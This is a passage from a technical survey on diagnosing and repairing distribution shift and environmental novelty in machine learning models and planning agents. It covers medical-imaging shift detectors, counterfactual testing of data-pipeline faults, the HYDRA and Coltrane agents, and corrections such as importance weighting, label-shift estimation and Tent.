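Anyone who sees only the recorded fevers cannot tell the last three rows apart, no matter how many patients arrive. The model's predictions don't help, because it predicts flu for 24% of patients in all three. The same observations are therefore consistent with a loss of 1.5 points or of more than ten.

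Labels would distinguish these three cases, but they don't identify every cause. A rate of 17% among recorded fevers could also arise if the clinic accepted the feverish patients in the same month that it adopted a stricter definition of flu. Labels show how the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes has changed, but not whether the change was in the world or in the measurement. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit for causal direction. A model's loss can rise by the same amount whether a change in the outcome changed the input or the reverse. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and observational data cannot, in general, determine the causal direction.

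Extra inputs help identify the cause of a shift only if the possible causes affect them differently. If a clinic records both temperatures and coughs, a flu season would increase both fevers and coughs, while thermometers that read too high would increase only the recorded fevers. An X-ray contains far more information than a temperature reading, so images are a promising place to look for differences between causes.

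### Separating label shift from covariate shift in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a detector that uses such differences and needs no new labels. It combines tests on the deployed classifier's outputs with tests on image features from a second network trained without labels. A change in how common a disease is should show up clearly in the outputs. A new scanner may hardly affect the outputs but still alter the features. In mammograms from 250 examinations, tests on the outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while most tests on features detected at least 80%.

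If either test finds a difference between recent images and a reference set, the detector looks for the cause in steps.

1. It estimates from the classifier's outputs how common the disease now is, on the assumption that only this has changed.
2. It resamples the reference images to match the estimate. If pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 30%, for example, the new reference set contains 30% pneumonia cases.
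3. It compares the image features again. If they no longer differ, the diagnosis is label shift.
4. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. If resampling also removed a difference in the classifier's outputs, the diagnosis is both shifts together.

The researchers simulated shifts by resampling public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The detector correctly identified 85% of label shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, it identified 89% of the covariate shifts that came from different scanners or data sources. Combined shifts were harder to identify, and with 1,000 images the detector identified 85% of them on average, but only 75% when the share of women and the rate of pneumonia changed together in one of the X-ray collections. These rates apply to single batches, unlike the published results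 for WATCH's diagnoses.

The detector's third step takes the lack of a significant difference as evidence that no covariate shift remains, so it could miss a subtle shift in a small batch. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a change in image characteristics can affect a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. A new scanner with this effect could lead the detector to report both covariate and prevalence shift when only covariate shift had occurred. The detector can't identify concept shift, so it would miss a new diagnostic guideline. It also doesn't distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner, because it classifies both as covariate shift.

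### Reproducing population changes and data faults

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in a population from changes in how it is measured. It separates the process that generates the true inputs X and outcomes Y from the pipeline that turns X into the recorded inputs X*. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the step that matches users to their listening records (a join) may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros. The records look similar in both cases, but in the second, subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

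Each explanation has an existing method for estimating accuracy without recent labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed, so it gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport matches current records with past ones and uses the past outcomes, which is correct if only the way the data was recorded changed. The researchers tested both methods on simulated changes, including a failed join that set listening to zero for half the users. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers that the model finds.

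| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when its assumption holds, but less accurate than assuming no change when it doesn't. Neither works well when both causes are present.

Leest and colleagues use evidence from the pipeline to decide which fault to reproduce. The pipeline can record whether a join succeeded, how old a stored summary is, or which version of the software computed a value. Suppose these records show that age is missing for 60% of current users and that the pipeline replaces each missing age with 33. The researchers then take older data with known outcomes, delete 60% of the ages and fill in 33. To reproduce a delayed update, they replace values with older ones, and to reproduce a changed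 conversion rule, they recompute the values from the original source data.

The next step is to reproduce the change in population. The method reweights the older users to resemble the current ones, but only on variables that the faults haven't affected, such as country in this example. It then runs the model on the altered and reweighted data and scores its predictions against the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of current performance. To estimate the gain from one repair, it runs the test again without that fault but with the current population and all other faults still in place:

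repair gain = performance with this fault repaired − current performance

This is the quantity that the Shapley average failed to provide in the example with two groups.

The researchers tested the method by adding known faults to real datasets whose populations already differed. The table gives the average error in estimated F1, in points out of 100. TableShift is a benchmark of twelve datasets, and "loans" is a dataset for predicting loan defaults.

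| Estimate based on | TableShift, missing data | Streaming, missing data | Streaming, stale data | Loans, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 11.37 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting on all inputs | 3.99 | 9.87 | 16.96 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 16.22 | 4.22 |
| Population change only | 3.80 | 9.51 | 9.02 | 3.29 |
| Data fault only | 3.95 | 10.23 | 11.57 | 3.08 |
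| Both | 2.63 | 6.84 | 8.46 | 3.39 |

Reproducing both changes usually worked best, but the errors for the streaming service were still large, and for loans, assuming no change would have been slightly better. The estimates of repair gain were more accurate. For missing data in the streaming service, their average error was 1.55 points, compared with 2.36 when the researchers ignored the population change and 3.25 when they assumed repair would gain nothing. Allowing for the population change reduced the error in estimated repair gain for every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

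A simulated twelve-week deployment showed how this could affect decisions. Five faults developed, and the true outcomes arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the join with user profiles was failing for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and a changed payment code mattered more. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the currency units, although a test that ignored the population change estimated the gain from this repair at slightly below zero. By week 12, restoring the out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the users who left.

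The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The injected faults had not caused the fall, and Leest and colleagues did not establish the reason for it. Reweighting assumes that users who are alike on the unaffected variables behave as they did before, so the method can't reproduce a change that breaks this assumption, such as a sudden new reason to cancel.

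The tests also favoured the method because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced and had the records needed to reproduce them. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as the method had information about fewer of them. But even with information only about the fault to be repaired, the estimated gain was closer to the true gain than an estimate of zero would have been. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault, and they have not yet tried the method on a real incident.

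### Tracing a shift through the system

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, proposes finding faults by drawing the whole system as linked causal graphs. One graph connects the system's main outputs, such as input features, predictions and business decisions. A more detailed graph for each part shows its internal steps and conditions that affect them, such as software versions and failed jobs. Another graph covers the outside world.

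Suppose the streaming service also has a model that ranks promotional offers, and its rankings suddenly shift. Engineers would begin with the main graph and use an attribution method, such as Shapley values, to find where the shift entered. If it entered through the decisions about which customers to contact, they would ask the team responsible whether its policy had changed. If it entered through the data on user activity, they would open the graph of the data pipeline, where an increase in parsing errors would explain the shift. If the earliest data in the pipeline had already shifted, they would check the graph of the outside world for causes such as a service outage.

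Leest and colleagues propose this procedure but have not tested it. The maps would take a lot of work to maintain, and each attribution would still depend on the arrows being right. The procedure does allow for an inconclusive result. For example, if user activity has changed and no known outside factor explains it, the result is "cannot determine", because the cause could be an undiscovered fault in the pipeline or an unrecorded change in the world, such as users reacting to a new product feature.

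## Finding what changed in an agent's environment

A planning agent keeps its assumptions about the world in a model it can simulate, so it can look for the cause of an unexpected result by changing that model. Suppose a robot pushes a cart and the cart barely moves. The robot changes one assumption in its model, such as the cart's weight, and simulates the same push. If the simulated cart now moves as the real one did, the change is a candidate diagnosis. It is also a proposed repair, because the robot can plan with the altered model straight away.

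A short run of observations usually fits many different changes. For example, the cart might be heavier, the push weaker or the floor rougher. The systems described here choose the smallest change that accounts for what happened. This works if the true change is small and the model can represent it.

### HYDRA's planning model and monitors

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a design for agents that find and correct errors in their own planning models. The researchers built HYDRA agents for three simulated worlds: CartPole++, a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions; Science Birds, a version of the video game Angry Birds; and the Minecraft-like pogo-stick task that the Tufts agents also attempted.

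The models are written in PDDL+, a planning language that describes a world through actions, events and processes. An action is something the agent can choose to do, such as pushing the cart. An event happens instantly once its conditions hold, as when a bird hits a block. A process changes the world continuously, like the one in CartPole++ that moves the cart at its current velocity and tilts the pole at its current angular velocity. The agent can't switch off events or processes, so its plans have to account for them. PDDL+ models are deterministic, and HYDRA handles chance by replanning when, for example, a felled tree yields fewer logs than the model predicted.

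Three monitors look for changes:

- An object monitor checks whether everything in view belongs to a known type.
- A reward monitor, used only in Science Birds, compares the reward for each shot with a neural network's prediction.
- A plan monitor simulates the agent's plan with the PDDL+ model and compares the simulated states with the observed ones.

The plan monitor contributes most to diagnosis, because HYDRA uses the same comparison to judge repairs. It computes an inconsistency score for a plan with n observed states:

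C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ · ‖observed stateᵢ − simulated stateᵢ‖

The double bars denote the distance between the two states. The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small errors in sensing and rounding build up over time. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the distances over four states are 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, the discounted distances are 0, 0.009, 0.024 and 0.044, and their average is about 0.019. In CartPole++, any score above 0.009 counts as a change.

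Mohan and colleagues set this threshold by hand for each world. In Science Birds, where the model is much rougher, the score is the difference between the bird's maximum height in the simulation and in the game, plus 50 points for each pig that survived in one but not the other. The threshold is 10, and the agent adapts only after the plan or reward monitor exceeds its threshold in more than three consecutive games.

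### Searching for a repair

HYDRA's designers choose which numbers in its model it may change and set a step size for each. In CartPole++ there are 14, including the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole, gravity and the force of a push. The agent can raise or lower each by one step, which makes 28 possible changes.

1. Start with the unaltered model.
2. Take the most promising repair so far and extend it by one permitted change, in every possible way.
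3. Simulate the original plan with each altered model, and compute the inconsistency with what the agent observed.
4. Rank the repairs by a weighted sum of their inconsistency and their number of steps, which favours short repairs.
5. Stop when a repair brings the inconsistency below the threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the main CartPole++ experiment, the cart became ten times as heavy after seven episodes. By the standard CartPole equations, a push of 10 newtons accelerates the original cart at nearly 10 metres per second squared when the pole is upright and still. The same push accelerates the heavier cart at only about 1 metre per second squared, so the real cart lags far behind the simulated one and the inconsistency score rises above 0.009. HYDRA adjusts the mass in steps of 1 kg, so the correct repair takes nine steps. In an example from the experiment, HYDRA added 9 kg to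 the cart's mass and changed nothing else, which lowered the inconsistency score to 0.0068.

There are about ten trillion sequences of nine steps (28⁹), although many have the same effect and the ranking lets HYDRA ignore most of them. A "focused" version of the search considers only sequences that repeat a single change, which leaves 252 candidates of up to nine steps. The full search found an adequate repair in 19 seconds, and the focused search found one in 1.34 seconds.

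The table gives HYDRA's results for several changes in CartPole++.

| Change | Effect on performance | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cart 10 times as heavy | Fell to about 40% of the maximum | About 100%, in as few as six episodes |
| Push twice as strong | Fell by 80–90% | Full recovery within a couple of episodes |
| Push four times as strong | Fell by 80–90% | Full recovery, after some wrong first repairs |
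| Pole three or four times as long | Fell | Substantial but incomplete recovery |
| Gravity raised from 9.81 to 20 | No significant fall | No repair attempted |
| Gravity raised to 40 | Slightly worse than at 20 | One repair attempted in 30% of trials |
| Gravity raised to 80 | The pole could not be controlled | No recovery, despite repeated repairs |

HYDRA made the wrong first repairs because it searches for a model that fits a single episode, which may not contain enough information. It corrected the errors after later episodes exposed them. With gravity at 80, HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but the forces on the cart and pole were so strong that the planner could not have kept the pole up even with a perfectly accurate model.

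Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the heavier cart, DQN's performance fell to about 20% of the maximum, and 300 further episodes of learning raised it to only about 40%. The difference between the two systems is large, but HYDRA started with a correct description of the physics and a list of quantities that might have changed, including the cart's mass. It therefore had to find only one number, while DQN had to relearn its behaviour from experience.

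### Birds, pigs and extra logs

HYDRA adapted more slowly in Science Birds. When gravity increased, birds fell short of their targets and the inconsistency score rose immediately. The agent altered its value for gravity and regained its earlier performance by the 28th game, about 20 games after the change. The time it took to find a useful repair varied widely among the five trials. The agent had missed some targets even before gravity changed, so a missed shot was weaker evidence of a change than a fallen pole in CartPole++.

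In the pogo-stick task, the change made wood easier to collect, because breaking an object produced two, three or five times as many logs as before. A plan based on the old number would still have worked, but it would have wasted time collecting unnecessary wood. HYDRA corrected the number after one game in all three versions, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000. A monitor that waited for performance to fall would have missed the change.

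The list of permitted repairs did not cover every change. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. No change to gravity, bird speed or pig strength would explain that. HYDRA fell back on moving the first target to the end of its list. The agent then shot the pigs in the right order and won some of its games. It did not win more often because it hit the harder pig only about half the time. A version without the fallback lost every game. The fallback lets the agent adapt without diagnosing the change, since it reorders the targets without representing the collapsing platform.

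The monitors also missed changes. The object monitor classified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, although the agent could still play the level. The reward monitor separated normal games well from those where gravity no longer affected birds, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. The area was only 0.53, barely better than chance, when a storm pushed the birds off course.

### Coltrane: several hypotheses at once

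HYDRA uses one model at a time and replaces it when it finds a better one. Coltrane, an agent built at the US company Charles River Analytics, keeps several explanations and continues to act while evidence accumulates. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes a version that plays the board game Monopoly and attempts the pogo-stick task.

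Coltrane represents each part of the game as a small program that generates observations with certain probabilities. These programs form a hierarchy, which for dice starts with individual rolls at the lowest level. The next level is a distribution that generates rolls, such as equal chances for the numbers 1 to 6. The level above that is a type of die, which generates distributions. A surprising roll can therefore lead to a new distribution of the same type or to a new type of die.

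There are infinitely many possible dice, so Coltrane can't assign a probability to each. Instead, it keeps a few hypotheses and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule can only compare hypotheses already on the list, so Coltrane also uses statistical tests to check whether each one could plausibly have produced the data. It detects a novelty when every hypothesis fails these tests.

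Coltrane then writes new hypotheses by making small changes to the programs of the old ones. Suppose it sees that the price of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, has doubled. The change might affect Boardwalk alone, every property of its colour, every property on that side of the board, or all properties. It might affect only purchase prices, or rents and building costs as well. Coltrane creates a hypothesis for each combination of a group of properties and a category of price, then drops those that later observations contradict. If Park Place, the other property of the same colour, still has its old price, Coltrane can drop every hypothesis in which purchase prices doubled for the whole colour. Changes to the layout of the board allow so many explanations that Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands.

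Meanwhile, Coltrane chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have turned out best. The simulations use its current hypotheses about the changed rules. Where those are still uncertain, Coltrane can rely on parts of the game that it understands, or choose a move that works under several hypotheses. It calculates its rules of thumb, such as which groups of properties are worth collecting, from the same prices and rents, so the rules of thumb change automatically when it revises a hypothesis.

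### How many rolls reveal a loaded die

Coltrane can reject a hypothesis faster when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. For example, a single roll of 8 refutes the hypothesis that a die is six-sided and numbered 1 to 6. A loaded die still rolls only numbers that a fair die could, so Coltrane needs evidence from multiple rolls to reject the hypothesis that the die is fair.

Suppose a die shows 1 a third of the time, with the other five faces equally likely at 2/15 each. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed rolls under the loaded die divided by their probability under a fair one. Each 1 multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/6) = 2, and each other number multiplies it by (2/15)/(1/6) = 0.8. If the die really is loaded, the average gain per roll, on the logarithmic scale used for CUSUM, is

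(1/3) ln 2 + (2/3) ln 0.8 ≈ 0.082 nats

Reaching a Bayes factor of 100 requires ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence, or about 56 rolls on average. If both dice in a Monopoly game are loaded in this way, that takes about 28 turns. A Bayes factor of 100 means a probability of about 99% that the die is loaded only if the odds were even at the start. If they were a thousand to one against, they would still be ten to one against after 56 rolls, and it would take about 84 rolls to make them even.

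Subtler changes take much longer to detect. If the die shows 1 a fifth of the time, reaching a Bayes factor of 100 takes about 1,200 rolls. These figures also assume that someone has already proposed the right loaded die. Coltrane begins with no specific alternative, so it has to reject the fair die first and then work out which faces have become more common.

### What Coltrane achieved

Loyall and colleagues first tested Coltrane on 11 Monopoly changes they had chosen themselves. It identified most of them within two to four games. The researchers report that it needed 25 games to identify altered dice probabilities and 100 to identify a switch to a single die. Each trial lasted only ten games, so these counts probably combine several trials. Coltrane never detected an increase in the repair costs on certain cards, which players rarely draw.

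They also played 100 games with each change, once with detection switched on and once with it off. The table gives some of the results.

| Change | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher repair costs on cards | 45 | 38 |
| Altered dice probabilities | 52 | 50 |
| Higher rent on Indiana Avenue | 34 | 45 |
| Red properties at a quarter of the price and ten times the rent | 43 | 64 |
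| Boardwalk extended to ten spaces | 39 | 61 |
| All 11 changes (1,100 games) | 484 | 545 |

The overall gain is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but 43 of the 61 extra wins came from the last two individual changes in the table, the only ones with significant gains of their own. Both gave a large advantage to a player who noticed them. The first row shows how much the results of 100 games can vary by chance. Coltrane failed to detect that change, so switching detection on should have made no difference, but it won seven fewer games with detection on.

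An independent team then tested Coltrane in about 120 tournaments of 20 games, and concealed the changes from its developers. Coltrane reported a change in 66% of the games that contained one. When it detected a change, it usually did so within a single game. It won 50.0% of games before the changes and 51.8% afterwards, against three opponents that the testers had designed to handle the new rules. It seems to have coped, but the results don't include a version with detection switched off, so we can't tell how many of the changes would have hurt its play.

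Coltrane did much worse on the pogo-stick task. In the concealed tests it detected 64% of the novelties and finished the task in 34% of the changed games. Loyall and colleagues' own tests suggest some reasons. When fences surrounded the trees, Coltrane detected the fences every time but scored zero, because its movement commands relied on teleportation. It also scored zero when the arena's outer walls changed to a different material, although this had no bearing on the task and the Tufts agent described earlier missed a similar change. Coltrane's planner seems to have run out of time forming hypotheses about the many unfamiliar blocks.

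In this version, the developers had built separate hierarchies for dice, cards, prices, colours and the board layout, much the same things their tests altered. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system. The system takes a description of the domain written in a traditional programming language and makes small edits to the program that predicts what happens next. Its developers give it no domain-specific guidance about which changes to expect. Loyall and colleagues report that an external evaluation and their own demonstrations showed Coltrane could characterise changes accurately and restore its performance to earlier levels or better.

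### Solving for the changed rule

An agent can sometimes calculate what changed without searching through a series of small steps. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this for Monopoly with answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules and a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies them.

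In their example, a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 left but observes $477. It then removes the fact that the fine is $50 and allows any whole number from 1 to 500. A further rule discards each value that would not leave the player with $477. Only a $23 fine fits, so the agent adopts it. Separate modules treat different parts of the rules as unknown in this way and can run in parallel.

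An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 hidden changes to actions, interactions and the relations between properties. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except 20% of the hardest changes to relations. It missed these because it never took the action that would have revealed them. For example, a new rule might require players to build evenly on all the properties in a colour group, which would affect only a player who owned the whole group.

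The logical solver was too slow for whole tournaments, so Thai and colleagues replaced it with Python code, and these tests therefore don't measure how well the solver works. In their own experiments, they compared the full agent with one that played the same way but had no mechanism for novelty. The full agent won 83.2% of games after changes to actions, compared with 76.4% for the other agent. The figures were 81.9% versus 68.5% after changes to relations, and 89.6% versus 72.5% after changes to interactions. The mechanism clearly helped, but the comparison switched detection, diagnosis and adaptation on or off together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from identifying the right rule.

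Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no explicit model of its opponents' strategies. If an opponent starts refusing trades it used to accept, no rule of the game has changed, so the solver has nothing to correct.

### Changed rules and changed starting conditions

A change in how games begin also leaves the rules intact. Loyall and colleagues mention a Monopoly game in which each player starts with $200 instead of $1,500. In Molineaux and colleagues' scheme, this changes the process that generates scenarios, whereas a new jail fine changes the environment's dynamics.

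With $200, every purchase and payment works exactly as before, so an agent that compares predicted and actual results will find no error. HYDRA's inconsistency score would also stay low, because each simulation begins from the observed starting state. Changing a rule would make the agent's model worse. The agent instead needs a new strategy for playing with little money, which it may be able to work out from the rules it already has.

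A change in how a game starts can look like a change in what happens during it if the agent arrives late. Suppose the agent reaches a forest halfway through each pogo-stick game and finds half the usual number of trees. The game may now begin with fewer trees, or a rival may have started cutting them down. The agent could find out which by checking the forest at the start of a game, but not by checking it halfway through more games.

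### Experiments that separate rival explanations

An agent can act to get the observations it needs to tell rival explanations apart. When Langley's underwater vehicle veers to the right, the cause could be a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. Travelling further in the same direction won't show which, but turning around will, because a current that pushed the vehicle to the right will then push it to the left, while a misaligned propeller will still turn it to the right.

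HYDRA's heavy cart has a similar ambiguity. Lowering the force of a push from 10 newtons to 1 also takes nine steps. With the pole upright and still, the standard CartPole equations then give the cart an acceleration of about 0.98 metres per second squared, compared with 1.00 for the heavier cart. Both repairs would explain most of the cart's sluggishness, and because they are equally long, HYDRA's bias toward short repairs doesn't separate them. Letting the pole fall without pushing the cart would be a better test, since the same equations show the pole gathering speed about 6.5% faster on the original light cart than on the heavy one. The choice hardly matters for balancing the pole, because both models lead to nearly the same pushes, but it would matter to an engineer deciding whether to unload the cart or replace its motor.

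The same reasoning applies to the jail fine. A player might have $27 more than expected because the fine fell from $50 to $23, or because the bank now gives everyone $27 each turn. A turn on which nobody pays a fine would show which explanation is right.

HYDRA runs simple experiments on unknown objects. It shoots a bird at them in Science Birds and picks them up in the pogo-stick task. However, it does not choose these actions by comparing the predictions of rival repairs. Coltrane, as Loyall and colleagues describe it, narrows down its hypotheses using whatever happens in the game. An agent could instead look for the action whose predicted outcomes differ most across its leading hypotheses, provided that the action is safe and worth the time.

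### Whether the true change is small and expressible

Loyall and colleagues defend the preference for small changes by arguing that novelty will usually alter an existing domain relatively little. This is plausible for their tests, because a benchmark designer introduces a novelty by editing a few lines or numbers in a simulator. Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA's repairs on changes that they expected it to handle. Both sets of results show that the search works when the assumption holds, but they give little evidence of how often it holds outside a game.

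Mohan and colleagues also assume that only one thing has changed, using an argument from machine diagnosis. If faults are independent, single faults are far more common than double ones. With ten components that each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that exactly one fails is 9.1%, and the chance that exactly two fail is 0.4%. But changes in an environment often have a common cause. A robot that moves from a laboratory to a wet field encounters lower friction, softer ground and different light all at once. These count as one change only if the model has a variable for the kind of place the robot is in.

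*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023), a short forerunner of the HYDRA paper, shows what can happen when the assumption is false. The experiments changed two CartPole parameters at a time, either pole length and gravity or pole length and cart mass. The paper's two example repairs each alter only one parameter, with one lengthening the pole by 0.3 and the other raising gravity by 1. Neither repair captures the full change, yet the agent returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes. These may have been intermediate repairs that the agent later improved. Still, the search accepts any model whose predictions are close enough, so it can stop at an incomplete diagnosis that is good enough for the task.

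An incomplete diagnosis may fail when the task changes. In Science Birds, a steady headwind would make birds fall short, much as stronger gravity does. HYDRA cannot add wind to its model, so it might raise the model's gravity until its usual shots were accurate again. The repaired model would then be wrong for shots at other angles, and for every shot once the wind dropped. Mohan and colleagues recognise that HYDRA can only change numbers on a list its designers chose, and they plan to let it add or remove conditions, effects and whole processes. That would cover more changes but also give the search many more candidate repairs that fit a few observations by chance.

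The size of a change also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Cutting the price of the red properties and raising their rents is two changes for Coltrane, which has a concept of colour groups. Without that concept, an agent would have to alter 21 numbers, since each of the three properties has a purchase price and six levels of rent. If it preferred small changes, it would then choose almost any simpler explanation over the correct one.

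Whatever vocabulary an agent uses to describe changes, some changes will fall outside it, and the agent then needs to recognise that none of its explanations is adequate. Coltrane's statistical tests can reject every hypothesis on its list, although Coltrane may still be unable to write a better one. HYDRA's search, as published, stops only when a repair meets the threshold, so it has no way to give up and report a change that its model can't represent.

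## Choosing a repair that fits the cause

In HYDRA, the diagnosis is itself a repair, but most systems need a separate step to choose one. For example, a team that knows its patient population has become older still has to decide what to do to the classifier. A repair that suits one cause can do damage when the cause is different.

| Cause | Usual repair | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Importance weighting: retrain on the old data, counting newly common cases more | Each kind of input leads to the same outcomes as before, and the old data include every kind that now occurs |
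| Label shift | Prior correction: rescale the predicted probabilities to the new rate of each outcome | Each outcome produces the same inputs as before, and the old probabilities were accurate |
| Concept shift | Collect new labels and retrain | The labels reflect the new relation, and it will last long enough to be worth learning |
| Data fault | Fix the pipeline | The model still suits the correct data |
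| New kind of object | Add a class | Someone can label examples, and training preserves the old classes |
| Blocked plan | Learn a new skill for the failed step | The rest of the plan still works, and the agent can practise safely |
| Harmless shift | None, but keep monitoring | The shift stays harmless |

### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting retrains a model on its old labelled cases, but counts each one in proportion to how much more common its input has become. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of input x, training minimises

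Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Weighting makes the data resemble the new population without any new labels. This helps most when the model is too simple to fit everyone. A straight line relating age to risk may not fit both young and old people well, and the weights move it towards whichever group is now more common. A flexible model that already predicts the right risk at every age gains little from weighting.

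Weighting also makes the data less informative. In the earlier example of a clinic whose share of elderly patients rose from 10% to half, each elderly patient in the old data counted five times and everyone else about 0.56 times. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 patients with these weights are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been elderly, weighting them up to half would have reduced the effective sample size to about 40, and the retrained model would depend heavily on those 10.

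### Correcting for a new base rate

Under label shift, a model's probabilities are wrong because they include the old rate of each outcome. Bayes' rule allows the new rate to replace it, with no retraining:

new P(y|x) = w(y) · old P(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) · old P(k|x), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

Here p(y) and q(y) are the old and new rates of outcome y. Suppose a disease becomes more common, rising from 10% of patients to 30%. The weight for having the disease is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and the weight for not having it is 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. A patient whose predicted probability was 0.40 now gets

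(3 × 0.40) / (3 × 0.40 + 0.78 × 0.60) = 0.72

If the clinic treats anyone who scores above 0.5, the correction reverses the decision for this patient and for everyone else whose original score was between about 0.21 and 0.5.

But the rate could also have risen from 10% to 30% through covariate shift, for example because the clinic now receives more high-risk patients. In that case, the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed, and the score of 0.40 was already correct. The table shows what happens to 100 patients with that score.

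| True cause | Patients who have the disease | Wrong decisions without correction | Wrong decisions with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| Covariate shift | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A few labels would usually be enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Among 20 patients with scores near 0.40, about 14 should have the disease under label shift and about 8 under covariate shift.

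The correction also needs the new rate, which nobody has measured if labels are missing. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the classifier's predictions. Let C be a matrix whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of old labelled cases with prediction i and true class j, and let μᵢ be the share of recent cases with prediction i. Under label shift μ = Cw, so the weights are

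w = C⁻¹μ

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. When 10% of patients had the disease, it correctly flagged 8% of all patients and wrongly flagged 9%. It now flags 31%. The two equations are 0.08w₁ + 0.09w₀ = 0.31 for flagged patients and 0.02w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 0.69 for the rest. Solving them gives w₁ = 3 and w₀ ≈ 0.78, the weights used above.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated for this estimate, but its predictions must differ between classes. With 500 recent patients, the standard error of the estimated disease rate is about 3 percentage points. If the classifier flagged 55% of patients with the disease and 45% of those without it, the standard error would be about 22 points, too large to be useful. Rescaling the model's probabilities, however, requires that they were accurate to begin with. Lipton and colleagues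 avoid this requirement by using the weights to retrain the model on the old data.

However, the estimator returns a plausible answer even when label shift is the wrong diagnosis. In the earlier fever example, the share of recorded fevers was the same whether the cause was flu season, patients sent by a nearby clinic or faulty thermometers. The estimator therefore gives a flu rate of 20% in all three cases, which is right only in flu season. In the other two, prior correction would wrongly raise the probability of flu for a patient with a recorded fever from 30% to 67%.

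### When reweighting cannot help

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model for predicting sepsis that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so investigators try importance weighting, but it hardly helps. The cause is different monitoring equipment, so the right repair is to calibrate the measurements.

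Importance weighting would fail if, for example, the second hospital's monitors read ten beats per minute too high, because it would give more weight to patients in the original data whose hearts really did beat faster, and they may well have been sicker. Subtracting ten from each reading would make the old model usable again. Retraining on the faulty readings might also restore accuracy, but the model would lose it again as soon as someone fixed the monitors.

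When a definition changes, the measurements are still right but the old labels are out of date. Butler and colleagues cite the revision of the criteria for sepsis, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. Reweighting old patients cannot convert their labels to the new definition. The hospital has to retrain on labels that follow the new definition, which it could get by applying the new criteria to its old records, if they contain the necessary measurements, or by waiting for new diagnoses.

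### Test-time adaptation

Collecting labels takes time, and a deployed model may have no access to its training data. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, do this by making the model more confident. They measure its uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

which is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. On the corrupted images in their experiments, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, which is their reason for using it as a training signal.

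Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These layers standardise each internal feature x, then rescale it:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, followed by x′ = γx̄ + β

For each batch of images, Tent proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training with those of the current batch.
2. It makes its predictions and computes their average entropy.
3. It adjusts γ and β in the direction that lowers the entropy, which affects the next batch.

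Together, γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The table gives error rates for three tests, two on heavily corrupted photographs and one on handwritten digits with a model trained on house numbers.

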